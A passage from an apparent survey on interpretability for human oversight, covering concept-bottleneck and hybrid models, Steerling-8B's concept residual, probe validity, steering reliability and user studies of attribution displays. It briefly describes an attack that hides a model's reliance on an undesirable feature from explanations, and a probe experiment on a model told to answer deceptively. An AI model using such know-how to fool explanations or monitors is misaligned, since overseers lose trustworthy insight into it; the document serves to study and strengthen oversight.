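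*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper that Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, sets a stricter standard. It calls an output conditionally interpretable from a set of concepts only if nothing else in the input adds information about that output. The hybrid model fails that test by design. The two papers don't fully conflict, since Barbiero and colleagues also treat interpretability as a matter of degree, but an overseer would need to know the degree.

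In a hybrid model, the unnamed activations have their own contributions, so the display can show the overseer how much of the score the named concepts leave out, with a line such as "unnamed features: +5" beneath them. This isn't possible in concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single one, because the leaked information is inside each concept's own representation. Parisini and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which developers removed up to 90% of the bird concepts from such a model and its accuracy stayed essentially the same. The display would then attribute everything the removed concepts used to cover to the few that remained.

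## Whether changing a concept has the effect its score predicts

A contribution score can be read as a prediction of how much the model's score would change without the concept, but the accuracy of that prediction depends on the method used to remove the concept.

### Editing an activation and editing a message

If an engineer sets the password activation to zero and leaves the other two alone, the forecast is exact: the helpdesk message's score falls by 1.8, from 0.5 to −1.3. The clerk who wrote the message can change only the text, and the network then computes every activation again. If the activations change by $\Delta a_1, \dots, \Delta a_K$, the score changes by

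$$\Delta s = w_k\,\Delta a_k + \sum_{j \neq k} w_j\,\Delta a_j$$

and the contribution score of concept $k$ predicts only the first term.

The remaining terms can reverse the result. In the version of the helpdesk where password mentions and routine wording have a correlation of 0.8, their standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.3. If one message's password activation is 0.1 lower than another's, its routine-wording activation is therefore 0.24 lower on average.

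| Change | Mentions a password | Routine wording | External recipient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| password activation only | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| wording changes as well, by the average amount | 0.8 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 0.54 |

With the other activations fixed, the score falls by 0.2, as the weight of +2.0 predicts. If the wording changes too, the score rises slightly. But the 0.24 is an average over existing messages, and a particular edit may have a different effect. For example, a clerk who replaces the password with asterisks might leave the wording as routine as before, in which case the weight predicts the result well. Finding out what an edit does requires making it and running the classifier again.

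Holding the other activations fixed can also create a combination that never occurred in training. Here, a password activation of zero is eight standard deviations below its average, while a routine-wording activation of 0.8 is two standard deviations above its own, and in real messages the two rise and fall together. The linear head still computes a score of −1.3, but the training data contained no such case to check that score against.

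This matters more when the edit comes before nonlinear layers, because their response to an unfamiliar combination may have little to do with how they treat real inputs. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, give this as a reason to distrust tests that delete concepts and measure how much the output worsens. They add that setting a concept to zero may not fully remove it and may disturb other concepts. They also cite an attack in which researchers hid a model's dependence on an undesirable feature for realistic inputs by changing its behaviour on unrealistic ones.

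### Steerling-8B and its residual

Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs described in August 2026, is the most ambitious attempt so far to build a language model whose contributions predict the effects of interventions. At each position in the text, its transformer layers produce a vector of activations $h$. An ordinary model would multiply this vector by the output weights. Steerling-8B first passes it through a concept layer, where one small network computes an activation between 0 and 1 for each of 33,732 named concepts. A second network does the same for about 100,000 "unknown" concepts, which the model learned without labels. Every concept also has a fixed vector. Multiplying each vector by its activation and adding up gives $\hat{k}$ for the known concepts and $\hat{u}$ for the unknown ones. The residual is whatever they leave over:

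$$\varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$$

If $W_y$ is the row of output weights for token $y$, the token's logit splits into three parts:

$$\ell_y = W_y \cdot \hat{k} \;+\; W_y \cdot \hat{u} \;+\; W_y \cdot \varepsilon$$

A known concept with activation $k_i$ and vector $K_i$ contributes $k_i\,(W_y \cdot K_i)$. Because concepts usually extend over phrases, Madsen and colleagues report one total for each chunk of text, typically a few sentences. They add up the concept's contributions to the tokens $y_t$ that the model actually produced:

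$$\Gamma_i = \sum_{t \in \text{chunk}} k_{i,t}\,(W_{y_t} \cdot K_i)$$

(A concept that adds 3 to one word's logit and takes 3 off another's gets a total of zero, so a chunk's list can omit a concept that strongly affected individual words.)

The paper sets conditions that such scores should meet. One is that the concepts take part in the computation that produces the output. The others are:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict how much an intervention changes the logit, within a stated tolerance.
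- **Validity:** training has prepared the model for the intervention. For concepts, this means keeping edits within the range of activations that the model normally produces.
- **Interpretation:** a concept's label accurately describes what its activation encodes. Leakage violates this condition even when the scores predict every edit correctly.
- **Coverage:** the concepts account for at least a stated fraction of the prediction, and the developers report the rest.

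Madsen and colleagues correctly describe the agreement as exact, but any concepts, even meaningless ones, would give exact sums and exact agreement. Suppose $h$ is (3, 1) and the output weights for a token are (1, 2), so the logit is 5. The model has one concept, "cooking", with an activation of 0.5 and a vector of (4, 0). The concept's part of $h$ is (2, 0), which contributes 2 to the logit, and the residual is (1, 1), which contributes 3. If we replace the concept's vector with an arbitrary one, (0, −10), its part of $h$ becomes (0, −5), which contributes −10, and the residual becomes (3, 6), which contributes 15. The total is still 5. If an engineer then sets "cooking" to zero and holds the residual fixed, the logit rises by exactly 10, as the score of −10 predicts.

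The residual has to stay fixed for this to work. If the software recomputed it after the edit, the residual would absorb the change and the logit would go back to 5.

Madsen and colleagues tried dropping the residual, which makes the concepts account for everything by construction, but the model lost so much capability that they restored it in the finished version. With the residual included and no edits, the three parts add up to $h$, so the output step receives the same vector it would receive without a concept layer. By the paper's equations, deleting the layer from the finished model would therefore not change any unedited predictions. Deleting a probe would not change them either.

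Unlike a probe, the concept layer shaped the model during training. The developers applied dropout to the residual, which randomly removes some of it, at a rate of 0.1 and later 0.3. For part of the training, they also replaced the predicted concepts with the labelled ones. Both measures push the model to put the information it needs into the concepts. The coverage condition is needed because how well they worked has to be measured.

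### Coverage and labels

Madsen and colleagues measure coverage by taking the absolute value of each of the logit's three parts, then dividing the sum of the two concept parts by the sum of all three. Average coverage rose from 0.62 early in pretraining to 0.851 at the end, and to 0.876 after another 150 billion tokens of training, when the residual made up about 12% of the absolute total.

But the 0.876 includes the unknown concepts, which have no names, so it doesn't measure how much an overseer could read. Absolute values also hide cancellation. If the known concepts contribute 10, the unknown ones −10 and the residual 2, coverage is 91%, although the residual equals the whole logit. In the cooking example, coverage is 40% with both the sensible vector and the arbitrary one. A figure for the named concepts alone, computed on the difference between two tokens' logits, would be more useful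 to an overseer and would not depend on the logits' zero point.

The developers tested the labels in a human study with two phases. In the first, nine annotators saw only the words that are unusually common in text with a given concept, and were asked to name the concept and rate how coherent the list was. Across 100 concepts and 303 responses, they found a recognisable concept 55% of the time, were unsure 27% of the time and called the list incoherent 17% of the time. In the second, eight annotators rated how well several candidate names fitted the words for 34 concepts, without knowing where each name came from.

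| Candidate name | Average fit, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| label in the concept library, written by a language model | 3.98 |
| label written by another annotator | 3.50 |
| label of a concept with a similar embedding | 2.72 |
| label of a neighbouring concept in the taxonomy | 2.08 |

The labels are evidently good names for the groups of words. But the study tested the library, not the trained model, so it doesn't show whether the model's activation for a concept matches what the label describes.

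Two other measurements come closer. A language model rated how well each label matched the words that the concept's vector promotes most, which tests what the concept does to the output. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. On the input side, the concept loss measures how well the activations predict the concepts assigned to new text. It was 0.002, which is weak evidence that "cooking" is active when the text is about cooking, because almost all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given chunk. The system that labelled the training text assigned about eight concepts to each chunk of new text, and a network that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have a loss of about 0.002.

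### Steering Steerling

Editing a concept's activation in the concept layer has, by definition, the effect its contribution score predicts. To steer the model, however, the developers add the concept's vector to the activations at every layer from some point onwards. This change passes through nonlinear layers, so the contribution score no longer predicts its effect. The developers tested this steering method on 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model scored each 128-token continuation from 0 to 2 for how strongly the concept appeared and for writing quality.

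| Model and method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| pretrained, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| pretrained, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| after further training, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering worked on average and brought out the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but it considerably reduced output quality. In the pretrained model, roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to a failure of validity, since the model's training had not included such injections. The model's design makes this possible because the network that detects a concept and the vector that represents it have separate parameters, so adding the vector does not necessarily activate the detector.

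The further training included four short phases in which the developers injected concepts and rewarded the model for responding. To isolate the effect of these phases, they ran a 10-billion-token version of the training with and without them. Including the phases raised the concept score from 1.21 to 1.24 and quality from 0.99 to 1.14. So the phases mainly made steered text read better, and ordinary further training accounts for most of the rise in the concept score.

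Suppressing a concept had a side effect that its contribution scores could have predicted. A concept's vector raises the logits of some tokens and lowers those of others, so subtracting it raises the logits it had lowered. When the developers subtracted "academic and commercial publishing", the model became more likely to produce unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". They now subtract only the positive effects. This is sensible for controlling the output, but the scores don't describe this modified intervention.

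Steering can create combinations of activations that rarely occur without steering, even when each activation stays in its normal range. For example, "ranked-choice ballot counting" may often reach 0.9 in political text but almost never does in a recipe. The validity condition, as stated for concepts, limits each activation separately, so it doesn't rule out these combinations.

### Explanations that have to reproduce the output

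Without a residual, the contributions no longer add up automatically, and whether they match the model's output becomes a real test. Kumar and Ahuja ran it on seven methods that explain an existing image classifier by finding concepts in its last layer. For each class $i$, a method supplies a few concepts and an importance $\alpha_{ik}$ for each. The test multiplies importances by activations, adds up the products, and compares the results with the model's logits:

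$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\,p_k(h)$$

where $p_k(h)$ is the activation of concept $k$. A stand-in like this for the original model is called a surrogate. After a softmax, its error is half the sum of the absolute differences from the model's probabilities, which is the amount of probability that would have to move between classes to make the two agree.

Kumar and Ahuja checked earlier tests, which had allowed more elaborate surrogates, by randomising explanations. For a classifier of everyday objects, they started with a perfect explanation, the model's own output weights, then randomised the importances, and finally the concepts as well. One earlier test doesn't use the importances, so it still gave a perfect score when they were random. Another trains a small network with a million parameters to rebuild the activations from the concepts. It agreed with the model's top class on 98%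 of images when both importances and concepts were random, but on only 9% with the perfect explanation. In the new test, the probability error rose from 0 with the perfect explanation to 0.862 with random importances and 0.883 when the concepts were random too.

They then gave each method five concepts per class. The best method, based on a sparse autoencoder, matched the model's top class on 99.2% of images, with a probability error of 0.195. HU-MCD, which represents concepts as subspaces instead of single directions, matched the top class slightly more often, at 99.7%, but its error was 0.384. CRAFT, a popular method, matched 90.6% with an error of 0.878. Matching the top class is evidently much easier than matching the probabilities. Some of the error may come from scale, since doubling every importance would change the probabilities but not the top class. Scale can't explain all of it,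 because even the autoencoder's class scores had a rank correlation of only 0.366 with the model's. An overseer who wanted to know why the model preferred one class to a close rival could get a wrong answer from any of these methods.

Three of the methods, including HU-MCD, can recover the logits exactly if they include a residual. Kumar and Ahuja leave the residual out because a user can't interpret it. Their "perfect" explanation has a similar defect, since a class's weight vector reproduces the logit without showing the user any concepts. The test also covers only the last layer, where the model's computation is linear.

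### Concepts that are present but unused

The question is more serious for probes, because nothing in how they are built ties them to the monitored model's output. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reviews two standard checks. In a control task, researchers give random labels to word types and fit the probe to those labels. If the probe does well, it can succeed by memorising words, so its accuracy on the real concept is weak evidence. In a removal test, they delete the probe's directions from the activations and measure how much the model's performance changes. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) uses a third design, which compares a probe's answer with the model's own yes-or-no answer from the same run. The questions come in pairs that ask whether one thing causes another and then the reverse. When the probe is right and the model is wrong, the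 information was available but didn't determine the model's answer.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, identify a reason why accurate probes can point in directions that a model doesn't use. Describe the activations by uncorrelated directions (their principal components), and suppose a regression probe is fitted to $n$ examples with a ridge penalty $\lambda$. The weight on a direction is

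$$w = \frac{\operatorname{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where $\operatorname{cov}$ is the direction's covariance with the target in the sample and $\sigma^2$ is its variance. Even a direction unrelated to the target has some covariance with it by chance, typically $\sigma\sigma_f/\sqrt{n}$ for a target with standard deviation $\sigma_f$. Without a penalty, its weight is then about $\sigma_f/(\sigma\sqrt{n})$, which grows as the direction's variance shrinks.

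With 8,000 examples and a target of unit variance, a direction unrelated to the target gets a weight of about 0.011 if its standard deviation is 1, and about 1.1 if its standard deviation is 0.01. A penalty of 10,000 shrinks these weights to 0.005 and 0.00009. Without the penalty, each direction's typical contribution, its weight times its standard deviation, is 0.011, so ranking by typical contribution would not place the low-variance direction higher. Its large weight matters when a researcher treats the weight vector as the model's direction for the concept and intervenes along it.

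The researchers tested this on Llama-2-7B, an open language model, with prompts about people born between 1900 and 1999. They took the activations for one person, replaced the component along the probe's direction with another person's, and checked whether the predicted decade moved to the second person's. For comparison, they trained one direction on the interventions themselves.

| Direction | Decoding error | Error after the swap | Angle to the intervention-trained direction |
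|---|---|---|---|
| probe without a penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| trained on interventions | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The unpenalised probe decoded birth years best on the examples used to fit it, but swapping along its direction left the error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Its decoding error rose to 0.38 on held-out people, against 0.28 for the ridge probe, so an auditor who checked held-out accuracy would have had reason to suspect it. That check would not have helped with a small transformer trained on sequences from a three-state process. The unpenalised probe decoded new sequences about ten times better than the ridge probe, but intervening along its direction had virtually no effect on the output. When the researchers fitted this probe to the full set of sequences, 91.5% of its squared weight lay on a single direction with a variance of about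 $10^{-18}$. An auditor could catch a case this extreme before intervening, by checking the variance along the probe's direction.

Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty that gave the best interventions, which biases the ridge probe's results upward. But all the directions they could choose from were fitted for decoding, so it is still informative that one of them lay close to the direction trained on interventions. On Llama-2-7B, raising the penalty too far made the interventions worse again. As the penalty grows, the weights become proportional to each activation's covariance with the target, as in a difference-of-means probe. The theory covers regressions on continuous targets, whereas most probes in use are classifiers, and the work includes only one large model.

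### Weights, contributions and the model's answer

An overseer's list usually ranks features rather than whole directions. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested which features on such a list affect the model. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and split its activations into 16,384 sparse-autoencoder features. Then they removed 16 features at a time and counted how often the answer switched between "true" and "false".

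| Features removed | Answers that switched |
|---|---|
| most aligned with the truth probe's weights | 6.1% |
| chosen for their contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| high on both the weight ranking and a ranking by the model's gradients | 12.1% |
| highest on the gradient ranking alone | 5.4% |
| random | 0.8% |

Removing the probe's entire direction switched about 18% of the answers, about as many as removing 16 features chosen by contribution. This supports ranking features by contribution rather than by weight, because a feature with a large weight has no effect on inputs where it is inactive. It doesn't show that the features represent honesty. When the researchers removed the 16 features that ranked high on both lists, 86 of the 90 answers that switched went from "true" to "false", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The experiment covers one layer of one model. Tiwari and colleagues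 also left out a logistic probe because its leading features depended on the penalty. At the strongest penalty, the overlap between its top 30 features and those of an unpenalised fit was 0.07, although the probe's accuracy stayed at 98% or above at every setting.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced a probe's score back through the model to the sparse features that produced it. They did the same for the logit of the next token and compared the two sets of features. The sets may differ because a model given a toxic quotation in a neutral report may detect the toxicity and still continue with a harmless word. In Gemma-2-2B, they removed the features found in only one set, then those found in both.

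| Features removed | Toxicity score (102.5 before) | Next token changed | Truthfulness score (41.9 before) | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| behind the probe's score only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| behind the next token only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| behind both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that the machinery that represents a concept is separable from the machinery that produces the output. The first two rows support this for toxicity. But the features involved in both account for the largest falls in each probe's score, and removing them often changes the next token, so the separation is partial. It is also unsurprising that removing features chosen for their effect on a token changes that token. And whether the next token changes is a narrow measure of whether the model uses a concept, since recognizing toxicity might affect the output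 several sentences later, when the model helps or refuses.

In the same work, the structure of these graphs predicted probe accuracy across layers and four concepts, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The more accurate toxicity probes tended to depend on a few strongly active features, whereas for truthfulness the dependence was more spread out.

### When steering along a direction fails

A causal test of a direction needs a comparison, since any large enough push will disturb a model. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) describes a design for the direction $d$ that separates one human language from another in a model's activations. The researchers add a multiple of $d$ to steer the model, and in a separate test they remove the direction:

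$$h' = h - \left((h - \mu)^\top d\right) d$$

Mean ablation sets the activation along $d$ to its average and leaves everything at right angles to $d$ unchanged. The average is a safer replacement than zero, which may lie far outside the normal range. The steering test also includes pushes of the same size in random directions. If these have as much effect, the result is not evidence that $d$ in particular matters. Random directions may be too weak a control, because activations may hardly vary along them. A direction with about the same variance as $d$ would be a stricter one.

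Steering can also work on average but fail on individual inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied this in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. The steering direction was the average difference between activations for answers that show a behaviour and answers that don't. Steering was more reliable where the individual differences pointed the same way, and where the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering direction.

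Suppose half of the differences are (1, 1) and the other half are (1, −1). Their average, (1, 0), is correct in the first coordinate but zero in the second, where the two halves need opposite changes. Every input gets this same change, so none gets the one indicated by its own pair of answers. If all the differences were (1, 0), the average would be correct for every input. Braun accordingly attributes the unreliability to behaviours that a single straight direction approximates poorly.

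A steering test may therefore fail because the model doesn't use the concept, or because it uses the concept in a form that one direction can't capture. A successful test is also ambiguous. Braun built steering vectors from seven styles of prompt and found that they pointed in distinctly different directions but worked about equally well. Successfully steering a model along a probe's direction shows that the direction can influence the output, but other directions might have done the same, and the model may rely mainly on one of those.

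## How people read ranked lists of contributions

An overseer seldom sees every contribution to a score. Software sorts them, cuts the list off somewhere, and may also drop the minus signs or the numbers. Suppose a version of the helpdesk classifier has no bias, flags any message that scores above zero, and gives one message these contributions:

- mentions a password: 5.0
- routine wording: −4.8
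- external recipient: 0.3

The score is 0.5, so the classifier only just flags the message. If "routine wording" had counted about 10% more, the message would have gone through.

### What each display leaves out

| Display | What the overseer sees | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| signed bars, sorted by size | 5.0, −4.8, 0.3 | the total, unless the chart prints it |
| bars without signs | 5.0, 4.8, 0.3 | which concepts count against flagging |
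| waterfall chart | 0 → 5.0 → 0.2 → 0.5 | none of these numbers |
| top one | mentions a password, 5.0 | the −4.8 |
| positive reasons only | mentions a password, 5.0; external recipient, 0.3 | the −4.8 |
| ranked reasons without numbers | 1. mentions a password; 2. routine wording; 3. external recipient | signs, gaps and total |

The list of positive reasons is probably the most misleading. Its two items add up to 5.3, which looks like an overwhelming case for flagging. A top-two list has the same fault if the software sorts from most positive to most negative, because the −4.8 comes last and is cut off. Sorting by absolute value keeps it.

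*A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) describes a waterfall chart as a stack of signed bars, each starting where the previous one ended. The stack runs from the average prediction to the prediction for this case. This makes cancellation easy to see, but the intermediate totals depend on the order of the bars. Adding the table's contributions from smallest to largest in magnitude gives totals of 0.3, −4.5 and 0.5, and an overseer shouldn't treat the −4.5 as meaningful. (The table starts from zero to keep the numbers simple.) The chart can also show only one output, so with several classes someone has to choose a logit or a difference between two logits.

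A ranking without numbers doesn't show how much the contributions differ in size. Another message with contributions of 0.6, −0.4 and 0.3 has the same score and the same ranking, but "routine wording" (−0.4) would have to count more than twice as much to reverse that decision.

A ranking also doesn't show how uncertain its order is. Suppose the weights are estimates, and the first two contributions have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.5. "Routine wording" would then outrank "mentions a password" in about 39% of refits, whereas "external recipient" would almost always come last. Some attribution methods also vary between runs because they use random sampling. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.944 between two runs of LIME on the same case. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) measures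 how well neighbouring features in a ranking can be told apart. For SHAP, every neighbouring pair was fully separable on two of four datasets, but on the other two the less important features overlapped more. Contributions computed directly from a fixed linear step don't vary between runs.

### Apartment prices

Whether these omissions matter depends on what people do with the display. Experiments have measured how well people predict the model's output, whether they catch its errors, how good their own decisions are, and how confident they feel. A display can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another.

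*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) showed this with a linear model. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices. In the first two, everyone who had the model's help saw the same apartments, the same eight facts about each, and the same predictions. The model used either two or eight of those facts, and its weights were either visible or hidden.

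People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were clearly the best at guessing what the model would predict. Their advantage over the other groups was about 12 times its standard error in the first experiment and 10 times in the second. But when they made their own estimates for ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Having any version of the model improved people's estimates, but on average they would have done better by copying its predictions.

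Seeing the model's weights made it harder for people to catch a large error. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see that weight corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The difference was about three standard errors in the first experiment and four in the second.

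People's confidence in a model didn't match how closely they followed it either. In the first experiment, they were 0.25 points more confident on a five-point scale in the visible two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, though they followed both equally closely. In the second experiment, confidence did not differ significantly.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers drew attention away from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the warning corrected the price more, and visible weights no longer made a significant difference. This supports their explanation, but the experiments varied whether people saw the weights and didn't compare ways of ranking contributions.

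### Data scientists and attribution charts

Technical training does not prevent misreadings. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model of people's incomes, charts of its feature contributions, and a tutorial on the charts. The researchers had planted problems in the data. For example, two features recorded the same information about education, so each looked less important than education really was. Only three of the 11 noticed this, although any expression of confusion or suspicion counted. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six issues in the test, but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

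In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, researchers showed about half of them charts with the feature names swapped, so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice a suspicion and rated the model no less ready for deployment. About two-thirds of all participants, across conditions, rated it on the "ready" side of neutral.

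The survey also compared SHAP charts with those of a generalised additive model, which sums one contribution per feature but lets each contribution follow a curve. Participants read the additive model's charts more accurately and found them less taxing. This is mildly encouraging for linear readouts, which are a special case of additive models. However, the two sets of charts also differed in design and described different models.

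### How many concepts?

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of the number of concepts in an explanation. They asked 125 people to mark which concepts were present in a photograph and to guess which of four scene types a model had predicted. Three groups saw explanations that were linear combinations of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and a fourth saw example images of each scene type instead.

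| Explanation | Present concepts recognised | Model's answer predicted | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| example images | not applicable | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

When explanations had more concepts, participants took longer and did worse at recognition, but their prediction accuracy stayed about the same. The recommended maximum of 32 concepts comes largely from a separate question about preferences, in which 82% of participants chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64.

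These results provide little evidence about how many contributions a person can weigh up, because the interface recalculated each class's score as participants marked the concepts. The researchers had also selected images for which marking every concept correctly would give the model's answer the highest score. Prediction errors therefore came mainly from misrecognised concepts. An overseer whose software has already detected the concepts has a different task, and might find 32 contributions easier or harder to use than these participants did.

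### Catching errors with concepts

Newer evidence is more mixed than the apartment experiments, which might suggest that showing a model's workings generally stops people from noticing mistakes. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 705 participants in total. In one, people classified emails as fraudulent or legitimate, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, they distinguished two species of sparrow, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each person judged ten items, eight of which the model had classified correctly.

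| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| none | 76% | 73% |
| its answer | 81% | 79% |
| its answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| its answer and six editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Overall, the three groups with help did not differ significantly. But on emails that the model got wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. This difference was only just significant, and Bogani and colleagues found no such advantage on the birds.

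The two results could both be right. If the display shows no time pressure in an email, a reader can check the email. The apartment model made its mistake because it did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. Its large weight on bathrooms was a clue, which the researchers used to design the unusual test cases. But participants had to notice the odd layout themselves and work out that the weight would make the model overprice the apartment. A list of contributions may therefore make a wrongly detected concept easier to catch than a missing one.

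Editing helped in only one of the studies, the one on birds. Participants in that study mostly changed the right concepts, editing 33% of those the model had detected wrongly and 5% of those it had detected correctly. They were right on 88% of the birds when they edited something and 79% when they didn't. On emails, editing made no significant difference. About a third of the people who could edit never did. Without them, the editing group's accuracy on birds was 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the model's answer. Motivation could explain part of this difference, since keener participants may have been more likely to try the controls. Bogani and colleagues reply that excluding people who never edited did not improve accuracy on emails.

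The interface showed whether each concept was detected, but not its weight or rank, so the studies are evidence about concept displays and not about contribution scores.

People may trust a decision too readily when a display attributes it to features. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that feature-based explanations increased reliance on an AI system whether it was right or wrong. When it was wrong, people with these explanations were less accurate than people with no AI. Explanations that used similar examples did better. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that combining the two kinds did not support better reliance than either kind alone.

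### Do people object to bad reasons?

Even if a display accurately shows a model's reasons, an overseer still has to recognise which ones are bad. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, asked 59 people to rate a simulated AI that judged from images whether trespassers near a railway were in danger. It explained each decision with five other images that it treated as similar. If all five shared a feature with the original, that suggested the AI used it, and if the feature varied, the AI probably ignored it.

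| Feature | Average rating when shared, out of 100 | Average rating when varied |
|---|---|---|
| distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| person's action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| background scenery | 55.0 | 53.6 |

People rightly gave higher ratings when the AI used relevant features. They should also have given lower ratings when it used the background, but only five of the 59 participants clearly did. Fourteen preferred a shared background, and the other 40 showed little preference. An instruction video had warned everyone that too much similarity could be a sign of poor robustness.

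People do object in some settings. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed people decisions by a loan model that favoured men. The displays that people understood best made them more likely to perceive bias, and people who perceived more bias trusted the model less. After accounting for perceived bias, the analysis found no significant direct relationship between comprehension and trust.

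The problem was much easier to find in the loan task, where "sex" appeared by name as one of five features, than in the railway task, where participants had to notice a background repeated across several images. Kaufman and colleagues also asked whether the model included potentially discriminating factors, which told people what to look for. An overseer without that prompt might miss more. This is a reason to give overseers of a concept model specific questions about the list, such as whether any concept on it should be irrelevant to the decision.

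### Bars, waterfalls and tables

Kaufman and colleagues' work is also the most direct comparison of common attribution displays. In its main part, 438 people each saw one of six displays for the same loan decisions. All the displays used the same contribution values and order of importance. The researchers asked participants whether the model would approve the loan, which feature mattered most and which features pushed the decision each way, then counted the correct answers.

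| Display | Average comprehension score |
|---|---|
| LIME: signed bars, with a separate chart of the probabilities | 41.2 |
| SHAP waterfall chart | 39.7 |
| SHAP force plot: positive and negative segments in one bar | 38.7 |
| ELI5: table from most positive to most negative | 36.3 |
| curves showing what would happen if each feature changed | 23.9 |
| if-then rules | 23.0 |

The large gap is between the four displays that state each feature's contribution and the two that require people to infer it. The questions may explain part of this gap, since they mostly ask for things the first four show directly. But when the researchers added explicit values to the curves and tested them on new participants, comprehension improved and awareness of bias rose by 0.22 standard deviations.

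The differences among the four attribution displays are harder to interpret. LIME's extra probability chart may have helped people read off the decision, so its score is not evidence that plain bars are better than a waterfall. People also did not have to predict the model's output for a new applicant without seeing its decision, so someone who read the charts perfectly might still be unable to do this.

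People were poor judges of their own understanding. The correlation between how well they thought they understood the model and how well they did was only 0.33. Data scientists in the earlier results were also confident in charts they had often misread, so confidence has been a weak guide to comprehension across different participants and tasks.

### Order, signs and words

None of these experiments shows people the same contributions in ranked and unranked form. The effect of ranking itself remains unknown.

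The closest direct test of order used sentences instead of scores. Munduku and Negre (2026), in *Learning from How Users Interpret*, gave 122 people recommendations for leisure activities, each with six sentences about matters such as price and travel. Software had estimated which kinds of information each person emphasised from what they had written earlier about other situations. Only the order of the six sentences changed.

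| Basis for the order | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| the participant's own earlier writing | 86.5% |
| another participant's writing | 66.0% |
| the average of the other participants' writing | 63.9% |
| a language model that saw the participant's profile and the sentences | 73.0% |

A gain of 20 percentage points from reordering six short sentences is surprisingly large, and somebody should replicate it. The gain may partly reflect memory, because people answered after the sentences had disappeared. The order had no reliable effect on whether they accepted the recommendation. If the result carries over to contributions, it would mean that order affects what readers take in. It wouldn't show that the largest contribution should come first, since the best order in this study followed the reader's habits.

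*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) proposed, based on psychology, that rule-based models show the most relevant rules first, because people may give extra weight to what they read first. This supports listing the largest contributions first, but the same tendency could make a reader overrate a contribution of 5.0 relative to one of −4.8. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) tested the order of correct and incorrect explanations across a session, not the order of items within a list. This order had limited effects at best, though seeing many failures early may have made people rely less on the model later.

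There is also no direct comparison of signed and unsigned values. The ELI5 table separated positive from negative contributions and scored below the signed bars, but the two displays differed in too many other ways to attribute the lower score to the signs or the sorting.

On numbers and words, most of the evidence concerns what people like:

- *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding AI-generated text to attribution charts raised perceived understanding. The gain was 0.46 rating points for people who saw the charts without text first, and 0.25 for people who saw them with text first. The effect on trust was weaker.
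- In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), laypeople gained most from added text, while experts preferred brevity.
- Participants with relevant expertise in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under European data-protection law, found SHAP charts confusing, and some suggested plain text for consumers.

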